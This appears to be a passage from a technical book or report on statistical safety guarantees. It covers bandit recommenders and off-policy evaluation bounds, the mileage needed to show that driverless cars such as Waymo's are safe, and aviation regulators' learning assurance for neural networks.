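The usual model of a recommender system is the contextual bandit. In each round, the learner receives a context, which is what the site knows about the visitor, chooses one item to show, and observes the response to that item only. If a visitor ignores an article about tennis, nobody finds out whether she would have clicked on one about the election. The model assumes that a choice has no effect on later visitors, so every episode is one step long and the factor H³ in the warehouse robot's sample count becomes 1.

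As in safe policy improvement, "safe" here usually means that a new policy performs no worse than the current system, or keeps at least a set fraction of its clicks or revenue. One bad recommendation does very little harm, and the company can switch back to the old system, whereas a collision is irreversible. The definition also leaves out any harm that clicks don't measure, so a policy that gained clicks by promoting a dangerous diet would count as safe.

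### LinUCB's confidence width

In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) introduced the LinUCB algorithm. For each article, it fits a linear formula that predicts the chance of a click from the visitor's features. It then adds α times the uncertainty of the prediction and shows the article with the highest total. The added term works like UCBVI's bonus and leads LinUCB to try articles with few views.

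The theory sets the width of this confidence band at

α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2)

which is 2.36 for δ = 0.05. Even if the user accepts a δ close to 1, α can't fall below 1.59. Li and colleagues remark that the value "may be conservatively large in some applications" and suggest tuning it. Their tuning plots for the Yahoo data run only from 0 to 1.4, so every width in them is narrower than the theory allows. If α was too small, the algorithms failed to find good articles, and if it was too large, they wasted visits on poor ones. The paper doesn't state which value it chose.

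The formula is conservative partly because, like Hoeffding's inequality, it allows for payoffs that vary much more than clicks do. Suppose 4% of an article's 10,000 views led to a click, and the model uses no visitor features. With α = 2.36, the band extends 2.4 percentage points on either side of the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends 0.4 points, so the formula needs about 38 times as many views for the same precision.

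In another respect, the formula makes α too small. It covers only one prediction at a time and is valid only if the recorded clicks are independent, but LinUCB's choices depend on earlier clicks. A union bound over a million predictions would raise α to about 4.

Widths that come with a full regret guarantee can be far larger. In *Parametric Bandits*, Filippi, Cappé and colleagues proved such a guarantee for a broader class of models that includes logistic regression. With 6 features, 10,000 rounds, δ = 0.05 and payoffs between 0 and 1, their formula multiplies the uncertainty by at least 184. Even if the learner showed the same article in all 10,000 rounds, the band would reach 1.8 above the estimate, which is more than the entire payoff range. This width performed poorly at moderate sample sizes in their preliminary experiments. They attribute this to repeated approximations in the proof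 and recommend a much smaller width based on a large-sample argument.

### Replaying the log

Li and colleagues tuned and tested LinUCB on a log of Yahoo visits, without showing its choices to any visitor. For each visit in turn, they checked which article the algorithm would have picked. If Yahoo had shown that article, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the response. Otherwise, they discarded the visit. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the kept visits are a fair sample of the live traffic the algorithm would have received, as long as visits are independent.

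With 20 articles to choose from, replay keeps only one visit in 20, so the 36 million visits in the test week would yield about 1.8 million usable ones. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) compared replay with tests on live Yahoo traffic and reported that replay was accurate.

The table shows clicks relative to showing articles at random. "Learning traffic" is the part of the traffic on which an algorithm explores, and "deployed traffic" is the rest, where it shows the article that currently looks best. The ε-greedy method explores by showing a random article in a fixed fraction of visits.

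| Method | Learning traffic, all data | Deployed traffic, all data | Deployed traffic, 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no visitor features | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Confidence band, no visitor features | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| ε-greedy, with visitor features | 1.31 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB, separate model for each article | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB, some features shared between articles | 1.66 | 1.73 | 1.48 |

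With all the data, LinUCB received only 1.5% more clicks in deployed traffic than ε-greedy with the same features, but 26% more in learning traffic. The confidence band therefore mainly reduced the clicks lost during learning, though it also helped when data were scarce. These results support the theory's idea of exploring where uncertainty is high, but not the width it prescribes for the band.

LinUCB's guarantee assumes the linear model, which is only an approximation because a click either happens or doesn't. Li, Chu and colleagues (2012), in *An Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Generalized Linear Models*, found that models designed for yes-or-no outcomes performed substantially better on Yahoo data.

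### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores without a confidence band. In each round, it draws a model at random, favoring models that are more likely given the data, and shows the best item under that model. Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, compared it with LinUCB on advertising. The visitors' contexts and the 66,373 ads were real, but the responses came from a model that was fitted to real clicks and then slightly altered. About 13,000 contexts arrived per hour over four days.

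| Method | Setting | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | Spread of models × 0.25 | 4.45% |
| | × 0.5 | 3.72% |
| | × 1 (standard) | 3.81% |
| LinUCB | α = 0.5 | 4.99% |
| | α = 1 | 4.22% |
| | α = 2 | 4.14% |
| ε-greedy | 1% random (its best setting) | 4.98% |
| No deliberate exploration | – | 5.00% |
| Random choice | – | 31.95% |

LinUCB did best here at α = 2, the largest value tried and close to the theoretical 2.36. But this α is not directly comparable to the one in the news formula, because the uncertainty here comes from logistic regression, which accounts for the small variance of rare clicks. At a click rate of 4%, α = 2 gives a band about as wide as α = 0.4 does in the news formula.

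Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, although at the time nobody had proved a regret bound for it over a finite number of rounds. It also handled delayed feedback better. In the standard model, the learner sees each response before making its next choice, but real systems update in batches. In a simulation with a million steps, delivering feedback every 1,000 steps instead of every step multiplied the regret of a confidence-band algorithm by 9.4 and that of Thompson sampling by 6.5. On Yahoo's news logs, Thompson sampling was significantly better than the other methods when updates came an hour apart. A confidence-band algorithm makes the same choice for similar visitors until the next update, so it repeats a mistake for the whole hour.

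Narrowing the spread of models often reduced average regret in Chapelle and Li's simulations, but in some runs the regret became very large. Someone who tunes a recommender for average clicks could easily miss those runs. A few bad runs may be acceptable to a company running hundreds of recommenders, but average regret is a less useful measure of risk for an engineer with one machine.

### When greedy choices are enough

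In the advertising test, the method without deliberate exploration came within 1.3 percentage points of the best result. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) found the same tendency across more than 500 classification datasets. It turned each dataset into a bandit problem by treating the possible labels as actions and revealing only the chosen action's outcome.

RegCB, which uses confidence bands, did best overall, and a purely greedy method was a close second. On 330 datasets not used for tuning, RegCB had only 7 more significant wins than losses against greedy, while greedy had 54 more wins than losses against ε-greedy. Methods designed to work under weaker assumptions were often too cautious on easy datasets.

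However, the ranking depended on how the costs were coded and how the settings were chosen. Coding the costs as 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0 raised RegCB's lead over greedy from 7 to 64. When Bietti and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each dataset, Cover-NU, which explores with several deliberately different policies, beat greedy by 93.

Greedy probably succeeds because visitors vary. Suppose a site currently shows sports to younger visitors and finance to older ones. People within each group still differ in location, device and reading history, so the site keeps learning how these features affect clicks on both kinds of article. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) calls this property covariate diversity and proves that, with two actions, a greedy learner is near-optimal when the property holds. Roughly, the features must vary in every direction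 within each group, no matter which straight line divides the visitors in two.

A feature that is the same for everyone breaks this condition. Models often include one, as Yahoo's did, to allow for articles that appeal to all visitors equally. Without variety, a greedy learner can fail permanently. Suppose two articles have click rates of 5% and 4%, the site has no information about its visitors, and it shows each article 20 times before choosing. There is a 20% chance that the better article gets no clicks and the other gets at least one, in which case the greedy learner never shows the better article again.

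The 2017 paper's remedy is Greedy-First, which starts greedily and explores deliberately only if the data show that the greedy approach is failing. Exploration can also arise by accident in other ways. Bietti and colleagues mention noise in the learning process and random tie-breaking, and *RIE-Greedy* (2026) studies regularization, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its data too closely.

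Greedy choices also produce logs that the company can't use to test its next policy. If every visitor with the same features saw the same item, the log contains almost no information about the alternatives.

### Certifying a new policy from old logs

Replay works well for single choices from a short list. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied sequences of choices, such as the ads one user sees over several visits. They wanted to calculate a lower bound on a new policy's average return using only records of the old policy.

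Their method uses importance weighting. If the old policy showed an ad with probability 20% and the new one would show it with probability 40%, the new policy would produce that record twice as often, so the record counts double. For a sequence of actions, the weight is the product of these probability ratios for each action. The average weighted return is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Otherwise, the estimate is too low on average, so a lower bound remains valid.

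The weights can become very large. If the new policy shows an ad with 90% probability and the old one showed it with 50%, the ratio is 1.8. Over 20 such choices, the ratios multiply to a weight of about 127,000. Such records are very rare, but an inequality that depends on the largest possible weight has to allow for them.

Thomas and colleagues compared four inequalities on the same 100,000 recorded runs of mountain car, a benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Returns ranged from 0 to 1, and weighted returns averaged 0.191. The largest weighted return observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion.

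| Inequality | What the bound depends on | Lower bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and observed variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | All observed values | 0.055 |
| New inequality | Observed values, capped | 0.154 |

Any policy earns at least 0, so the first two bounds are vacuous.

The new inequality replaces every weighted return above a cap with the cap. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap must be low enough to limit extreme values without discarding too much of the return. The method uses 5% of the data to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound. In this example, the best cap was about 100, which reduced the correction for extreme values from roughly 130,000 to 0.01.

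### Two million users

The second test used a simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 50 company's website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The policy chose between two classes of ad, 20 times per user. Users clicked an average of 0.0765 times each under the old policy and about 0.086 times, or 12% more, under the new one.

With the new inequality, Thomas and colleagues needed records from 2 million simulated users to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better than the old one. The lower bound was then 0.077, barely above the old policy's average, and it rose to 0.0803 with 5 million users. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with about 20 million users.

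A live trial would have needed far fewer users. If clicks are roughly independent, showing the new policy's ads to about 33,000 users would typically be enough to establish the same improvement with the empirical Bernstein inequality, without any weights. A less rigorous normal approximation gives about 2,600. Most of the 2 million are therefore needed because the policy is tested before anyone is exposed to it.

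A learner that sets aside part of the log for testing can also use such a bound to decide whether to accept a new policy or keep the old one, as in SNPL. Some applications replace the inequality with a t-test or a bootstrap, which need less data but give only approximate confidence. These approximations are especially risky when heavily weighted records are rare, because a sample may not contain any.

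All of these methods assume users will behave as they did when the company collected the log. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) describes this assumption as typically false in digital marketing. Waiting for more users narrows the bound but also makes the oldest records less relevant.

### The price of a revenue floor

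Sometimes a company has no suitable log and must explore on live traffic. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company whose total revenue must always stay at or above 90% of what its present system would have earned. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, treats the permitted 10% loss as a budget. If the present system earns 0.5 per visit, each visit it handles adds 0.05 to the budget. An experiment that earns nothing uses up 0.45, so nine ordinary visits offset one complete failure. The algorithm experiments only if the budget would not fall below zero under a cautious estimate of past and present earnings. With probability at least 1 − δ, expected revenue never falls below the 90% floor, though actual revenue may do so by chance.

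Without a floor, regret grows roughly as √(nK), where n is the number of visits and K the number of alternatives. The floor adds a term proportional to K/(αμ₀), where α is now the permitted fractional loss and μ₀ the present system's average payoff. This term grows only logarithmically with n, so the extra regret per visit shrinks toward zero. A simpler strategy, which builds up the whole budget before trying any alternative, multiplies the regret instead of adding to it. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the added term in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

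In the simulations, the present system earned 0.5 per round and the four alternatives earned 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. For 10,000 rounds and a 10% permitted loss, the theorem with its simplest confidence widths limits regret to about 27,500, of which about 23,000 comes from the requirement to stay within the permitted loss. Choosing the worst option every time would give a regret of only 2,000, and never experimenting would give 1,000. The bound doesn't fall below the regret from never experimenting until about 380,000 rounds.

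The extra regret from the safety constraint scaled as the theorem predicted, but it was far smaller than the bound. Wu and colleagues plot it without giving figures, but they report that Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of the unconstrained algorithm. Not knowing the present system's payoff in advance made relatively little difference.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the floor to systems that use visitor features. *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) covers systems that show several items at once. Its regret bound has a main term that grows as d√T and an added term that grows as d², where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds. With 36 features and a million rounds, the added term is about 4% of the main one, ignoring constants. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires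 actual earnings, not just expected ones, to stay above the floor, and suggests this version for uses such as health care and investment.

### Rankings and the click model

Search engines show a ranked list, which makes clicks harder to interpret because users often don't look at the lower results. To correct for this, a learner needs a click model, which gives the probability that users examine each position. If that probability is 20% for the fifth result, each click there counts five times.

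If users examine the fifth result half the time, this correction makes it look 2.5 times as attractive as it is. More clicks only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Even with billions of clicks, a ranking worse than the present one could pass a test that uses a lower bound calculated this way.

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, keep the production system in use until a high-confidence estimate from its logs shows that the learned policy is at least as good. This protects against errors from small samples, but it still relies on interpreting the clicks correctly. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, reduce that reliance. Their method gives no reward during training for moving results further than a set limit from a ranking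 already known to be safe, which limits the possible loss without assumptions about user behaviour. When they simulated users who behaved very differently from the click model, a method whose safety depended on the model became unsafe, while theirs did not. The limit also restricts how much the new ranking can improve.

### Why loose bounds cost less here

A bound that overstates the data needed by a factor of a hundred may delay a website's decision by days, but it can make a robotics project impossible, because websites collect data much faster. At 300,000 visitors a day, a website could collect 2 million user records in about a week, if each visitor's record were complete. The warehouse robot would need almost four years for 2 million one-minute runs. In the example above, the revenue-floor bound becomes informative at 380,000 visits, which Yahoo's random traffic passed in about two hours.

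A website can also limit its losses without a theorem. If it tests a new policy on 5% of otherwise similar traffic, it loses at most about 5% of its clicks, even if nobody in the test group clicks on anything. It is therefore reasonable to choose α by trial and error, whereas doing the same with SafeOpt's β could damage the machine.

Exploration still reduces clicks. Visitors who saw random articles clicked about 44% less often than those in LinUCB's deployed traffic would have. Yahoo could accept this loss on part of its traffic, but a site with 500 visitors a day would need 11 years to collect 2 million records, and its articles and readers would have changed long before then.

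Feedback is plentiful only for outcomes that the site records. The site can log a click within seconds, but a visitor who follows bad medical advice may never report what happened. A recommender can therefore have billions of logged visits and very little data on that kind of harm.

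## Operating records and the data needed to show that failures are rare

Aircraft and driverless cars have a different problem from websites. Investigators record almost every fatal crash, but fatal crashes are so rare that a short record gives little information about them. The task is also to show that a finished controller seldom fails, rather than to learn a new one.

The zero-failure formula used for the warehouse robot requires about 3/p trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p. Unlike most learning bounds, this one is close to the number actually needed. If a tester accepted systems after half as many trials without a failure, she would accept 22% of those that fail at exactly the rate p. A different formula can't reduce the number of trials needed if she has only the number of failures to go on.

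### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that this target excluded software faults and ask whether anyone could show that software is that reliable.

The zero-failure formula gives 3 billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million hours of flying, so confirming the target would take 30 such fleets, each flying for 30 years.

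Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. The first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear in a test of one copy, or 114 years in a test of 10,000 copies.

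They also examined the reliability growth model, a common shortcut that extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, because a bug with so small an effect almost never causes a failure.

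Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the new estimate.

### 275 million miles without a death

Road deaths are more common than the failures these aviation targets allow. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

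The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the software never changes. The benchmark covers all types of road and vehicle, including motorcycles. The required distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

The most important assumption is that nobody dies during the driving. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, before anyone could estimate its death rate to within 20%.

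For injuries and crashes, which are much more common, they expected a few million failure-free miles to be enough. That forecast has held up fairly well. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then, too few to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, published a peer-reviewed comparison at 7.1 million driverless miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that this comparison found a crash rate 55% below the human rate.

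### What Waymo's mileage has settled

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's number. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published reductions imply these counts:

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
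|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. Even for serious crashes, the 95% interval around a count of three reaches only 8.8, far below 58.

An unfair comparison is a more plausible source of error, because human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. To address this, Teoh and colleagues, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, read the crash reports that US regulators require and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, close to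 Waymo's own figure.

The agreement between two different methods is reassuring, although both rely on Waymo's mileage data. About half of the Waymo vehicles in those 64 crashes had nobody inside, which explains part of the reduction in injuries. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the gap might be smaller for a careful driver. Other driverless operators publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can make the same comparison for them.

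It isn't yet clear whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test this statistically, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have averaged only about 1.1 over that distance. Drivers with the average human risk would have had none about a third of the time.

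Whether 271 million miles could be enough depends on the benchmark and on how many fatal crashes have occurred. In Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers, 2.2 vehicles were involved in a fatal crash per 100 million miles on city roads, excluding freeways. This rate is only a rough benchmark for Waymo because it doesn't match the places where Waymo drives most. But it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of people killed, so it is a better comparison for a fleet's record than the national figure.

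| Fatal crashes in the record | Miles needed, national benchmark (1.09) | Miles needed, city benchmark (2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

The website Humanoid Liability lists one fatal collision involving a Waymo, in San Francisco in January 2025. Waymo counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, leaving aside any cases for which it still lacks a police report. With one fatal crash, the record would pass the city benchmark but fail the national one, and with two or three it would fail both.

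Kalra and Paddock asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before selling rides. They concluded that test-driving could not prove safety as measured by deaths. Waymo collected most of its miles by running a taxi service, so passengers and other road users bore the risk while the company gathered evidence.

### Using prior evidence

An engineer can reduce the mileage needed if she has other reasons to believe that the car is safe. Bayesian inference represents those reasons as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as data arrive. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps little if she starts with no information. After t hours without a failure, she should expect an even chance of another t hours without one, so she would need a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more.

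A strong prior helps more, but a full probability distribution over failure rates is hard to defend. Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have worked on conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs she can justify and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

Suppose that, before any driving, she is 90% sure that the car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate, p. (Here p is 1.09 per 100 million miles.) The least favourable prior puts the 90% at exactly p/10, since an even safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 10% just above p, where a car that misses the target is hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is worse than human drivers are

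(0.1 ÷ 0.9) × e^(−0.9pn)

To be 95% sure that it isn't, she needs these odds to be at most 1 to 19. This requires 0.9pn to be at least ln(19/9), or 0.75, so n is about 76 million miles. Her prior has cut the requirement from 275 million miles by almost three-quarters. (The two figures differ slightly in meaning, because the Bayesian 95% is a probability that this particular car meets the target.)

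The reduction in miles depends heavily on her being 90% sure at the start. If she were only 50% sure, she would need 300 million miles, so the prior wouldn't help. If she claimed 90% when her evidence justified only 50%, then after 76 million miles without a death she would think she was entitled to be 95% sure, when the right figure was 68%. Even with the 90% prior, a single death would raise the requirement to at least 311 million miles.

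Justifying the 90% is difficult. One argument is that the developer's earlier products all met the same target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone who starts knowing nothing about the developer's methods, the chance of another success after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Showing by mileage alone that just one of those eight products had a tenth of the human fatality rate would take about 2.75 billion miles. The new product must also be similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software.

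### Precursors and simulated danger

Less serious crashes are more frequent than fatal ones, so an engineer could count those and infer the rate of deaths. This works if the ratio of minor to severe crashes is the same for the automated car as for the drivers whose crashes were used to calculate it.

Waymo's own figures show that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes may not be the same for its cars as for human drivers. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or death. At that rate, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but they included only three. The mix of crash types also differs. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 recent crashes with an injury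 or a deployed airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

The human ratio was too pessimistic in this case, but it could be too optimistic for deaths. Littlewood and Strigini note that software tends to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than under increasing stress. Such a fault might kill someone without first causing a series of minor crashes.

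Simulation can also reduce the number of miles needed by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck in the rain once per million miles, and the car would kill the pedestrian in 1% of these encounters, or once per 100 million miles. Ruling out such a rate would take about 300 million simulated miles of ordinary driving without a death, but only 299 simulated encounters without one.

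Importance sampling is the general form of this idea. The simulator makes dangerous conditions more common, and the engineer weights each result by the ratio of its probability on a real road to its probability in the simulator. Thomas and colleagues used the same kind of ratio to correct advertising logs.

The result depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed frequencies. If pedestrians step out ten times more often than assumed, the true risk from these encounters is ten times the calculated one. The calculation also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the human drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the ways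 people get killed now, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal error that only the software makes.

More computing power doesn't remove this limitation. A million simulated copies running in real time could complete Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in about 14 months, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated world.

### Software updates and new cities

Strictly speaking, every software update resets the mile count to zero, because the updated car is a different system. Anyone who still counts the old miles is assuming that the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

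Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that dividing them would leave too little data for each. Waymo (2026) reports a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. Human drivers would have about ten serious crashes and one fatal one over those 50 million miles. A release that stayed in use for three months could therefore be compared with human drivers on serious injuries, but not on deaths. The hardware changes too. In October, Waymo (2026) announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas.

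Waymo's problem with school buses shows why evidence is needed that a fix worked. Its cars had driven past stopped buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said that corrected software was fully in place by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…* reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025. This suggests that the fault survived, but because the fleet has grown, it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the problem would not have shown up in crash counts alone.

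Crash rates from new cities are also weak evidence at first, because they are based on few crashes. In the data that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes was 84% below the benchmark.

Waymo has driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. It had about 7 injury crashes there, clearly fewer than the 56 expected from human drivers. It had no serious crashes, but human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.9 over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time. Showing from Atlanta's record alone that Waymo has fewer serious crashes than human drivers would take nearly 14 million miles without one. Using the other cities' records instead requires assuming that their roads are similar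 enough to Atlanta's. Those records provide little evidence about some conditions, such as snow, because none of the five cities gets much of it.

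## What standards and regulators ask of statistical guarantees

Once the warehouse engineer has a certificate or a clean test record, she still has to persuade her employer, an insurer or a regulator that her robot is safe enough to use. In several industries she would do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

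### One number in a safety case

Suppose the robot uses a neural network to spot people in its path, and stops when it sees one. Part of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network misses a person in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 |
| Context | This warehouse, with the lights on, at up to 1.5 metres per second |
| Evidence | 3,000 test encounters without a miss |
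| Argument | The tests are independent and typical of real encounters, the network has not changed since, and so many successes would be unlikely if the claim were false |

The zero-failure formula covers only the last part of the argument. The engineer needs separate evidence for the rest, such as a record of how she chose the test encounters. If the warehouse later adds a night shift with dimmed lights, the 3,000 results will still be accurate but will no longer support a claim about the robot's work.

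Whether a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough for the network also depends on how often a miss leads to an injury. If the robot meets 200 people a day, that rate allows about one miss every five days. A soft bumper that prevents injury in 99% of those cases would reduce injuries to about one every 500 days, if the bumper doesn't tend to fail in the same situations as the network.

A learning bound, such as the PAC-Bayes bound for robot policies, would be a different kind of evidence. It gives an upper limit on how much larger the error is on new data than on the training data (the generalisation gap).

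### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have considered such bounds explicitly. Engineers can check conventional aircraft software by tracing each requirement to the code that meets it. They can't do this with a neural network, which usually has millions of parameters that mean nothing individually.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops automated flight systems, began studying alternatives in 2019. In 2020 they published their first report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), which EASA called a first major step towards defining "learning assurance". In draft guidance quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA said the main challenge was "providing guarantees that the training performed on sampled data sets can generalize" to data encountered in operation.

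The CoDANN report proposed a development process drawn as a W-shaped diagram. Developers set requirements, collect data, train a network and test it on data they have not used before. They then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, check it again, and have the data and learning process independently verified.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) covers the later steps and stresses that the conversion must not lose the performance guarantees obtained during development. It also warns that evaluating several networks on the same test set can invalidate a guarantee unless developers control this reuse carefully. By the union bound, a developer who wants to choose freely among 10 networks and still rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence needs about 5.3/p failure-free tests of the chosen network, instead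 of 3/p.

The CoDANN reports and EASA's 2021 draft concentrate on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The US project described next also excludes systems that keep learning in operation. The bounds therefore apply to a fully trained network that interprets images. None of this work uses the theorems about learning a policy by trial and error, such as the SAH³/ε² rate.

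### A bound for a runway-landing network

The most detailed public calculation comes from a project that Daedalean carried out with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that guides a small aircraft to a runway using a camera. One network finds the runway in the image, and a second estimates six numbers that describe its position and shape. Conventional software converts these into the aircraft's position relative to the runway.

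Generalisation bounds can be divided into two types. Some are based on the complexity of the network or its training, and these usually need no data beyond the training set. Others are based on evaluation, and these need a large separate dataset but make few assumptions about the network.

Balduzzi and colleagues say that classical complexity bounds, such as those of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, are usually vacuous for deep networks. For example, the VC formula for designs from random samples requires about 4 billion images for a network with a VC dimension of 1 million and an accepted failure rate of 1%. Collecting them at six images per second would take about 22 years of continuous flight. Newer bounds are tighter because they use properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed, but they are still weak. In the example that Balduzzi and colleagues cite, the bound guaranteed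 just over 5% accuracy on a standard image-recognition task where the measured accuracy was 65%.

They recommend evaluation-based bounds for the performance guarantee, and complexity-based bounds to help detect networks that are too complex or have memorised their training data. The project had time to illustrate only the evaluation-based bounds.

The calculation uses normalised errors, which are the errors divided by the standard deviations the network predicted for them. If these follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation below 5, a million independent test images are enough to estimate the average normalised error to within 0.029. The limits on the averages and spreads of all six numbers hold at once with 99.99999% confidence. For one coordinate of the runway's vanishing point (where its edges would meet in the distance), the limits on the average normalised error are 0.255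 and 0.313.

This bound is far from vacuous, and it could be tightened without more data. By the same calculation, none of the six standard deviations exceeds 0.863. Using that figure in the formula instead of 5 would reduce the margin from 0.029 to about 0.005.

However, Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect the million images. They took the averages and spreads from their validation data, which they had used during development, and assumed for the sake of the example that a million test images would give the same values, an assumption they call optimistic. They estimate that collecting the images would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labeling them would take 20 professional annotators about six weeks.

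### What the runway calculation leaves open

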